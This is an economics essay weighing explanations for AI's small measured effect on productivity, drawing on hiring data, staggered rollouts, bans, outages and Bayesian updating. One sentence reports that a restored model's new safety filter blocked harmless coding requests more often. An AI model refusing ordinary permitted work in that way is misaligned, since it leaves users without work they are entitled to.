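| Reliability threshold | Fall where checking is cheap | Few, since people still check | Rise for experienced staff who can judge AI's work | Shift from doing work to checking it |
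| Diffusion lag | Fall first at early reorganisers | Late, if at all | Little change at first | Little change at first |
| Measurement failure | Hold up while staff reorganise the firm, or fall while output wrongly appears to fall too | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | More time on training and redesign |

### Why hiring moves before layoffs

A firm that needs fewer people can usually shrink by not replacing everyone who leaves. Suppose it has 100 junior analysts, and 20 quit or are promoted each year. To get down to 95, it hires 15 people instead of 20. Employment falls by 5% and hiring by 25%, and the firm pays no severance. If AI proves less useful than expected, the firm can hire 25 the next year. Hiring therefore reacts sooner and more sharply than employment, and the drop affects young people most because they are looking for a first job.

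Firms may also cut hiring before AI can do any of the work, because training a graduate is an investment. Suppose a graduate costs $30,000 more than she produces in her first year, then earns the firm $15,000 a year for three years. Hiring her is worth $45,000 − $30,000 = $15,000. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will take over the job after the first of those three years, the expected return drops to 0.5 × $45,000 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $30,000. That only covers the first-year loss, so the manager no longer has a reason to hire her. The manager has much less reason to lay off a trained analyst, who brings in $15,000 a year until AI takes over the job.

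According to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, thinks employers who expect automation see no point in training new graduates. He also blames an oversupply of graduates. If he is right about employers, entry-level hiring could fall sharply even if AI's capability were overstated. We'd expect junior hiring to fall without layoffs if firms only believed that AI would soon work, though many people take that pattern as a sign that it already does.

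### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

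The gap opened because hiring fell. Departures also fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay barely diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also looked at how people use Anthropic's Claude for the tasks in each occupation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over to the model, and they found no similar pattern for uses in which it assists a person. This is consistent with AI already replacing work. But managers who cut hiring because they expect AI to replace work later would probably choose the same occupations.

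Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed jobs, so a 19% shortfall in those jobs is roughly 0.19 × 0.57 × 10% of employment. If AI had done all the work of the missing jobs with no loss of output, productivity growth would have been about 0.3 percentage points a year higher. That is close to the gain implied by the hours workers say they save.

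The shortfall may also be smaller outside ADP's sample, which leans towards large firms. In the American Community Survey, a government household survey, employment growth for young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. That gap is within the margin of error, while the gap in ADP's data for the same period is 13.2 points. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms that ADP doesn't cover. The finding is therefore fairly secure for white-collar industries but much less so for the whole economy.

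Government records from employers show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared combinations of industry and state, and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most AI-exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring dropped immediately, which is evidence against the view that AI was doing their work, because so few firms used AI yet. The timing fits better with firms' expectations about AI, or with some other cause that was already affecting hiring in 2022.

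#### What happened to pay

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. The ADP data don't show such a large fall in earnings, but the results are compatible, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers average earnings for her major but not for programmers.

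*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found the reverse of the ADP pattern. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth in those that use AI most was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, they could easily have missed a fall in employment limited to the youngest workers. They attribute the wage effect to AI, but it is absent among top earners and largest among service workers, which is odd because surveys find the least use of AI in personal services.

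### Removing the rival causes

Several other changes affected white-collar hiring in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and began to cut back. A change in tax law stopped firms from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. And firms that had got used to remote work could more easily send jobs abroad.

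Critics mainly argue that the timing of the hiring decline doesn't fit displacement by AI, as Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) do in *Looking for the Ladder*. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release.

Researchers try to remove such causes by comparing groups that share them.

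- Comparing ages within an occupation removes anything that hits the whole occupation, such as weak demand for software. It doesn't remove a general hiring slowdown, which hurts newcomers most.
- Comparing occupations within an age group removes whatever hits all young people, such as that slowdown. It fails if exposed jobs differ in other ways, for instance by requiring a degree.
- Comparing jobs within a firm removes shocks to the firm, such as expensive credit. It fails if the shock hits some of the firm's jobs harder than others.

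These comparisons suggest that interest rates are a minor cause of the relative decline in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment fell by 17.9 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Work that is very sensitive to rates, such as construction, can be hardly exposed to AI. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. Using a different method, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

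Over-hiring in technology and the tax rule should matter most for software, but leaving out computer occupations hardly changes Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate, and leaving out technology firms lowers it only slightly. Offshoring is harder to rule out. The gap does appear in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which are difficult to move abroad. But the economists Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring.

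Only the adjustment for education changes the estimate much. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it, from 18 points to 9. The lower figure is better if graduates' jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if they suffered because AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

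The critics are partly right about timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only undid the boom, by late 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, but exposed occupations kept losing ground for more than three years, including after interest rates had started to fall. That makes AI a more plausible cause than it was in 2023.

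### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest headline number, a shortfall of about 1.5 million white-collar jobs, comes from a November 2026 report that the Burning Glass Institute produced with RAISE US, an organisation that Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report extends the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

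Slightly less than half of the gap is therefore a fall in employment. The rest is growth that the trend predicted but that didn't happen, so its size depends on whether the trend is right. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend after 2019 anyway, the gap shrinks by nearly half a million.

A comparison with the past also doesn't rule out other causes, such as higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring, both of which the report itself mentions. Its figures on job advertisements are a little more informative because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. But those industries may also have hired too many junior staff in 2021 and 2022, which would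 have raised the average.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

These studies measure whether AI could affect a job, or whether people somewhere use it for such work, but not whether the firm that stopped hiring uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark because they linked survey answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours. Their late 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and teaching.

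"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" compared Danish workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release, and did the same for workplaces. The differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the study rules out effects above 2%. American users say AI saves them 5 to 6% of their working time. If Danish users save as much and their employers had cut their hours to match, the study would have detected the drop. But 85% of the Danish users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

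Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several occupations exposed to AI, but workplaces that encourage chatbot use did not lose them faster than others. The early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and the largest effect consistent with the data would explain 0.14 points of that, less than a quarter. This is the best evidence so far that AI use did not cause the early part of the decline.

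Comparing workplaces that support chatbot use with those that don't can't rule out AI as a cause of weaker hiring. A manager whose firm has never used a chatbot can still freeze hiring because she expects AI to do the work soon. If such freezes were equally common at both kinds of workplace, the comparison wouldn't detect them, and Humlum and Vestergaard name them as a possible cause alongside the wider economy. The two groups also overlap, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to support it. The records stop in December 2024, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now.

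### A 5% fall, worked through

Suppose 100,000 customer-support agents work 40 hours a week and together resolve 100 million queries a year. A year later, there are 95,000 agents. AI may have replaced some of them, firms may have cut staff in the hope that AI could do their work, or customers may have had fewer questions.

| | AI does the work | Firms cut on hope | Demand fell |
|---|---|---|---|
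| Queries resolved | 100 million or more | 95 million and a growing backlog, or 100 million with overtime | 95 million, no backlog |
| Weekly hours per agent | 40 | 40, or 42.1 with overtime | 40 or fewer |
| Queries per hour | Up at least 5.3% | No change | No change |
| Pay | Flat or lower for routine work | Pushed up by overtime and the need to keep staff | Flat or lower |
| Vacancies a year or two later | Still low | Back above normal | Recover with demand |

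Output per worker is a poor guide to whether AI has taken over the work of agents who left. If a company cuts 5% of its support agents and still resolves the same number of queries, output per worker rises by 5.3%, whether AI does the extra work or the remaining agents work overtime. Researchers therefore need output per hour. They also need to count a query as resolved only if the customer doesn't have to call again, because otherwise a bad chatbot will look productive.

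Pay is weaker evidence than the table suggests. If AI answers the easy queries, the remaining human agents handle harder ones, and their average pay may rise even as demand for agents falls.

Rehiring is the strongest sign that firms cut hiring only in the hope that AI would do the work, but it can take years to appear. If a fifth of its agents leave every year, a call centre that stops hiring will be 20% short within 12 months, and will soon have to rehire if AI can't do their work. A law firm that stops hiring graduates can give their work to older staff, and may not run short of experienced lawyers for five years. Young workers' employment has not rebounded in the ADP data, but because rehiring can be this slow, that is only mild evidence that firms are not acting on hope alone. AI's rapid progress, which has kept giving firms new reasons to hope, weakens the evidence further.

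Offshoring can produce the same figures as the first column. If the firms moved 5,000 jobs to Manila, domestic employment would fall by 5%, the number of queries resolved would hold steady, and nobody would be rehired. To rule this out, researchers have to count the hours of contractors and foreign staff as well.

A 5% fall in employment can also accompany a larger gain in productivity. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson points out that higher productivity lowers prices, which leads people to buy more. If AI lets each support agent resolve 10% more queries, and cheaper support leads companies to offer 4.5% more of it, employment falls to 1.045 ÷ 1.10 = 95% of what it was. If they offered 10% more, employment wouldn't change. Steady employment in an exposed occupation is therefore poor evidence that AI hasn't raised productivity there.

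### The pattern to look for

The most useful result would be a fall in hiring, with steady or rising output, at firms that use AI heavily but not at similar firms that use it little or not at all. This would be very unlikely if AI's capabilities were overstated. If expectations alone were reducing hiring, output per hour wouldn't rise, and a rise in interest rates would affect both groups of firms.

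If hiring falls equally at heavy users of AI and at other firms, as in Denmark, the cause is probably something they share, such as expectations or the economy. If hiring falls only at the heavy users and their output falls too, those firms have cut too far or are losing business. If heavy users produce more per hour and hire as many people as before, AI is working and the firms are using it to grow.

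So far, researchers have found only parts of this pattern. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that finance, information and business services have been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output grows. Effective AI would have this result, but so would a correction of over-hiring, and nobody can distinguish the two without a comparison group. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19%, for young workers in the states where people use Claude most. But states differ in many other ways, and researchers can't match ADP's firms to records of AI use because the firms are anonymous.

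As with productivity and margins, researchers should measure each firm's AI use before the study period and add up output across the whole industry. Competition is a particular problem for hiring data because heavy AI users may take customers from other firms, whose hiring then also falls, hiding the difference between the two groups.

Denmark is probably the best place to try. Humlum and Vestergaard already have AI use, hours and hiring for the same workplaces, and their method can detect changes of 2%. They couldn't measure output because their data on firms' revenue stopped in 2022. With revenue and employment records up to 2026, they could test for the whole pattern and cover a period when AI could do far more.

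## Finding and using natural experiments

Firms and workers choose whether to use AI, so users usually differ from non-users even before they adopt it. Randomised trials avoid this problem but are getting harder to run. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* explains that METR can no longer easily find a representative control group of programmers, because those who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

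Bans and outages affect people whether or not they volunteer. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes access to AI, or the rules for using it, for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to how well those people were doing.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a company answers customers' questions from two offices. It gives an AI assistant to its Denver office in March and to its Dublin office in September. The table shows how many questions the average support worker resolves in a day.

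| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver (AI from March) | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| Dublin (no AI yet) | 22 | 23 | +1 |

The two offices perform equally well in April, so comparing them in that month alone would show no benefit from AI. Denver has improved by 15% since February, but Dublin improved too, perhaps because the company fixed a fault in its product, so AI may not explain all of Denver's gain. The difference-in-differences method subtracts Dublin's gain of 1 query a day from Denver's gain of 3, which leaves 2. Without AI, Denver would have reached about 21 queries a day, so the gain from AI is 2/21, or 9.5%.

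The calculation assumes that without AI, Denver would have improved by as much as Dublin. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can look for signs that the assumption is wrong.

- The gap between the offices should have been steady before March. If Denver was already catching up, AI doesn't deserve credit for all of the two queries.
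- If researchers pretend that the assistant arrived in November and repeat the sum on earlier data, the answer should be close to zero.
- Something AI can't affect, such as how quickly the warehouse ships spare parts to each office's customers, should not have changed in Denver alone.
- Dublin should be unaffected by Denver's assistant. If the company starts sending its hardest queries to Dublin, Dublin's figures get worse and AI's benefit looks too large.

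Why Denver went first also matters. If managers chose it because its agents were keen and improving, the comparison is biased.

Not everyone with access to AI uses it. If only half of Denver's agents open the assistant, an average gain of two queries across all agents means four for each user. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) applies the same division to firms, which it sorts by the share of their November 2022 payroll that went to occupations generative AI can perform. Suppose one group of firms has AI use ten percentage points higher than the next, and its productivity has grown by 0.5% more. The gain per additional user is then 0.5% ÷ 0.1 = 5%. This estimate will be wrong if the groups also differ in some other way, for instance if the pandemic raised demand for digital services, and very imprecise if they use AI about equally.

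### Which events test which explanation

A useful event changes one possible obstacle and leaves the others alone.

| Event | Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some staff get AI early | Staff still waiting | Overstated capability | Early users produce much more |
| Users lose access | Users who keep it | Measurement failure | Neither the amount nor the quality of work falls |
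| A much better model arrives | Firms that can't use it yet | Overstated capability, reliability threshold | Output stays flat although the model now does the work dependably |
| The price falls but the model stays the same | Work where AI was already cheap | Cost | Use doesn't rise where AI was expensive |
| New firms enter | Incumbents in the same market | Diffusion lag | New firms produce no more per hour |
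| A rule stops requiring checks | The period before | Reliability threshold | Use and cost don't change |

### Staggered rollouts

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025; first released in 2023) is the best-known study of this kind. A company gave a conversational assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents at different times, so those still waiting could serve as the comparison group. Access raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

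This is good evidence that even an early language model could help with paid work, without years of reorganisation first. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could do the job alone, because a person still dealt with the customer. It is also compatible with flat national statistics, because if 2% of a country's workers became 15% more productive, national productivity would rise by about 0.3%.

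*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to contact customer service again. The faster service is still a gain if the repeat rate did not rise. But the ratings alone would have suggested that AI solved more problems.

Outside customer support, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a staggered release on the petition site Change.org, which gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. The wording of petitions changed, but the petitions were no more successful. Perhaps the tool didn't write persuasively enough, or perhaps petitions compete for the same readers, so that improving petitions across a whole country would give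 none of them an advantage, as with the rivalry between firms described earlier.

Rollouts that last weeks or months mostly show what AI does inside an unchanged organisation. The Decoder describes a randomised experiment at 66 companies in which people who used AI spent about two hours less a week on email. The researchers found no clear sign over six months that participants using AI put the saved time into other work. We'd expect this if diffusion lag is the explanation, but the experiment ended too early to show whether a gain would follow.

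### When users lose access

If AI has been contributing in ways that statisticians miss, taking it away should reduce the amount or quality of work more than it reduces official output. Researchers therefore need to count the work directly, for example by tracking documents finished or code written.

#### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Two teams studied how the block affected programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and reached opposite conclusions about beginners.

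*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) first reported that the chance of an Italian professional releasing software fell by about half for two working days. But only about 2.4% of these professionals released software on a typical day, and their total activity didn't measurably fall.

Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced this analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before and after the ban. They found no overall change in output. Less experienced Italian users became more likely to produce something on a given day, which suggests that ChatGPT had been misleading or distracting them.

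*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the ban, Italians started projects, changed code and proposed changes 6.4% less often than expected. The drop was 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, and more experienced groups showed no significant change.

The longer period doesn't explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of 7.9% in the first week alone. The choice of measure may matter more, since Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything that day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every action. A beginner who worked on more days but took fewer actions in total would look more productive by the first measure and less productive by the second.

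The 6.4% drop also depends on the baseline. Relative to the other two countries, Italian output was about 6% higher two months before the ban than in the week before it. None of the earlier weeks differs significantly from that last week, so the study passes the usual test of parallel trends. But if you average the weekly estimates and use only the last four weeks before the ban as the baseline, the drop shrinks to about 4%. Output recovered once the ban ended, which suggests the effect is real.

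Some people got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, and in the use of the anonymity network Tor. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell 5.2% in projects whose languages Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects whose languages it didn't. We would expect this pattern if some people switched to Copilot, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

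If the 4 to 6% drop is real, ChatGPT was helping programmers produce a little more open-source code, which GDP mostly leaves out because they give it away. That would be a measurement failure, but one far too small to hide an economic boom.

#### Outages

Outages are shorter than bans, but there are many more of them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu compared outages at Anthropic and OpenAI with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose records show both when a trader releases a new automated trading program and what the existing programs do.

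On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to 0.67 of its usual level. It was 0.82 one day later, 0.66 two days later and 1.23 three days later, as some of the delayed work came out. The net loss over the four days was 15%, or about 0.6 of a normal day's releases, though the margin of error runs from almost no loss to more than a full day's releases. The average outage lasted only about 3.6 hours, which by the same estimate would lower same-day releases by 17%.

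The checks gave mixed results. During outages, the same traders released other kinds of software at about the usual rate, and most programs already running traded normally, as expected if they don't depend on AI from minute to minute. But forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which existing programs also carry out, dropped to between a quarter and a half of their usual level. Wu could not explain the drop, so the outages may have happened to fall on unusual days. On Base, a second blockchain, releases did not change across all outage hours combined, although some narrower comparisons show a drop.

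Even a clear drop during an outage would measure how much people depend on AI, which can be more or less than what it adds. A programmer who expects the service back this afternoon may take a long lunch instead of writing code by hand. If AI normally makes her 10% faster, the outage will make its contribution look much larger. People may also keep what AI has taught them. Wu cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months stayed faster when it went down. An outage study would understate how much AI had helped those agents.

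Researchers also need to confirm that users lost access. A provider's own logs are safer evidence of this than commercial estimates of website traffic, which come from models and may not preserve sudden changes such as outages (*Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, 2026).

#### The school bans

In September 2026, New York City banned students from using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* Researchers could use New York's rule to compare the progress of students in the last year of middle school with that of students in the first year of high school, and check whether the gap differs from the gap in earlier years.

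Studying the ban could show whether AI helps children learn, if the ban changes what they do at home as well as in class. It can't explain much about weak productivity growth. Pupils don't produce market output, and America's national accounts value public schooling mostly at cost, so better or worse learning would not appear in GDP until the pupils had jobs.

### Better or cheaper models in unchanged firms

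When a better model comes out, a firm can switch to it overnight while its staff, contracts and procedures stay the same. If output rises within weeks, the old model was limiting output. If the new model does the work dependably and output still doesn't rise, the obstacle is probably in the firm.

Researchers would look at where the gain came from to tell whether the old model lacked capability or was unreliable. The problem was capability if people now hand over tasks that the old model always failed, and reliability if they stop checking the model's work on tasks that the old one usually got right.

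#### The interruption of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, when the US government applied export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company couldn't verify nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. If it could have verified nationality, Americans would have kept access and made a useful comparison group. The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and access began to return on 1 July.

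The interruption could help measure what Fable 5 added over its predecessors, but it can't show how much AI as a whole was contributing. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company's other models stayed available.

The model's return may be a more useful natural experiment than its removal. Anthropic restored the model on its own platform first and said the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. Most firms had chosen their cloud supplier long before and for other reasons, so those that had to wait are a reasonable comparison group, provided the wait was long enough to have a measurable effect. However, the restored model had a new safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to the older Opus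 4.8, which complicates the comparison.

Subscription rules created another difference in access. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) quotes an announcement that from 20 July the more expensive plans would include the model, while subscribers to cheaper plans would pay for it by use. Heavy users tend to choose expensive plans, so researchers would have to compare each group with its own past and exclude anyone who changed plan after the announcement.

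#### Price cuts

If cost is the obstacle, a price cut should increase AI use most on long jobs. In the earlier example of a $600 freelance project, an AI that cost $150 had to succeed 25% of the time to break even, ignoring the cost of checking. A 20% price cut would lower that threshold to 20%. For the contract summary, where AI cost $2 and checking cost $28, the same cut would lower it only from 25% to 24.7%. If AI use rose on long jobs but not short ones after a price cut, that would suggest cost was the obstacle.

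Companies often cut prices and improve models on the same day, which makes the effects of price and quality hard to separate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price 20% below Fable 5.1's, but customers also got a new model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is a cleaner test of the effect of price if it is only as good as the models firms could already buy. Its main attraction is then the price, though some firms will also like keeping their data in-house.

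### New firms against incumbents

If diffusion lag is the explanation, new firms built around AI should outperform incumbents because the new firms have little to reorganise. Researchers could test this in a narrow market, such as bookkeeping for small shops, by comparing the hours that new and old firms spend on the same standard job.

New firms have always differed from old ones, so the change in the productivity gap between them matters more than its size. Suppose that firms under two years old produced 10% less per hour than incumbents in 2018, because they had few customers and inexperienced staff, and produce 5% more in 2026, a shift of 15 points. If the shift was 3 points in plumbing, where a language model can do little of the work, AI might account for the other 12.

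Founders will naturally choose the easiest markets. A new bookkeeping firm, for example, may take clients whose records are all online and leave those with paper receipts to older competitors. Investors may also subsidize prices below cost, and firms that fail drop out of the data. To deal with these problems, researchers would give new and older firms the same random set of jobs, measure hours worked instead of comparing prices, and include every firm founded in a given year.

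Those biases all make new firms look good, so if the new firms still produced no more per hour, that would be strong evidence against diffusion lag, at least in markets where a newcomer doesn't need a licence, private data or years of trust. A change in licensing law would allow a better test in other markets. If one state let firms without a licensed professional do some kinds of work and its neighbour didn't, researchers could compare how costs changed in the two states.

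There is already some evidence that a firm's organisation affects how quickly it adopts AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) estimates that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's job advertisements that offer remote work raises the share asking for generative AI skills by about 0.4 percentage points. To separate cause from correlation, the study uses an instrumental variable, an outside influence on remote work that should affect AI hiring only through remote work. Within the same firm, jobs that had gone remote also became more likely to involve AI. Differences in the available models can't easily explain this, because every job in the firm could use the same ones. But the study measures demand for AI skills rather than output, and a firm can hire people with those skills without producing more.

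### Rules that loosen as evidence builds

Reliability thresholds are hard to observe because firms rarely record when they stop checking AI's work. Some regulators, however, specify in advance when checks will be relaxed. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

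The number of patients in each stage limits how much reliability it can demonstrate. If the AI makes a serious error with probability e, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. A clean record over 100 patients therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. An undetected error rate of 3% may be tolerable for an acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill.

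In the first stage, researchers can estimate the AI's success rate directly by comparing what it proposed with what the doctor approved. The estimate will be too high if busy doctors approve proposals without looking closely.

The later stages test whether checking was the obstacle. Patients just before and just after the 100th should be similar, so a sudden fall in waiting times or costs would probably be due to the new rule. If the service grows quickly once doctors check only a sample, that supports the reliability explanation. If it doesn't grow, patients may not want it, or there may be another obstacle. With so few patients, only a large change would be detectable.

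With driverless cars, the checking has already stopped. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

California nonetheless barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A threshold based only on the average crash rate would not have predicted the ban. Regulators also care whether a machine fails in ways a competent person wouldn't, and they can tighten a rule as well as loosen it.

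The order also created a natural experiment. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, so other states can't serve as a comparison group, but its cars kept running on city streets. Researchers could estimate how many rides the restriction prevented by comparing trips that became much slower without a freeway to trips that never needed one.

The removal of safety drivers from robotaxis tests the reliability threshold more directly. A robotaxi with an employee at the wheel saves little over an ordinary taxi, so rides should stay few until the employee leaves the car and then rise quickly. Companies remove the drivers at different times in different cities, so cities without them can be compared with cities that still have them. A slow rise afterwards would not be enough to show diffusion lag, because a company also has to build the cars.

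## Combining the evidence and fixing thresholds in advance

The table lists what each explanation predicts for the next year or two. A dagger marks cells in the same row whose predictions agree, at least at first, which means that kind of data can't tell those explanations apart.

| Evidence | Overstated capability | Reliability threshold | Diffusion lag | Measurement failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
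| Success on real projects | Low | Uneven from one attempt to the next | High † | High † |
| Share of firms using AI | Levels off, or use stays shallow | Up † | Up † | Already high, with large time savings |
| Measured productivity of heavy users | Flat † | Up where checking is cheap | Flat †, then up | Flat † or down |
| Margins of firms using AI | Flat † | Up where checking is cheap | Down, then up | Flat † if customers get the gain |
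| Prices of services AI might do | Flat † | Down where checking is cheap | Flat †, then down | Flat † in official indexes, down on customers' bills |
| Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs | Down †, then recovers | Down † where checking is cheap | Down †, first at early reorganisers | No clear prediction |

Every row of the table has daggers, so no single kind of data can settle the question, but a combination might. For example, overstated capability and diffusion lag both predict flat productivity and prices for now, but they make opposite predictions about how well AI performs on real projects.

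The reliability and diffusion-lag explanations are harder to separate, because they differ mainly in which firms they predict will gain most, and national averages can't show that. The reliability explanation predicts the largest gains at firms that can check AI's work cheaply, while the diffusion-lag explanation predicts them at firms that reorganised first.

### Updating by likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule can combine different kinds of evidence. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the new observation if that explanation were true. It then divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

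The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If flat profit margins have a probability of 0.8 under overstated capability and 0.3 under measurement failure, the ratio is 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7, so observing flat margins multiplies the odds of overstated capability against measurement failure by about 2.7. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

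The next table starts from equal odds and uses two observations from earlier sections: the flat margins outside big technology companies and the sixfold rise in the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| | Overstated capability | Reliability threshold | Diffusion lag | Measurement failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
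| Probability of flat margins | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After flat margins | 32% | 28% | 28% | 12% |
| Probability of a sixfold rise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After both | 20% | 34% | 34% | 12% |

For overstated capability, the first step is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The four products add up to 0.625, and 0.2/0.625 = 32%.

Two of the assumptions are questionable. One is the 0.3 for measurement failure, which assumes that firms would usually keep part of a large hidden gain as profit. If competition forces firms to pass all of it on to customers, flat margins are just as likely under measurement failure as under diffusion lag. Changing the 0.3 to 0.7 raises the final probability of measurement failure from 12% to 24%.

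The other doubtful choice is to count the rise in the automation rate but ignore its level. The best model still fell short on five projects in six, which counts against diffusion lag and measurement failure because both explanations assume AI is already good at the work. Halving their probabilities in the fourth row, to 0.3 and 0.25, gives 25% for overstated capability, 44% for reliability, 22% for diffusion lag and 8% for measurement failure.

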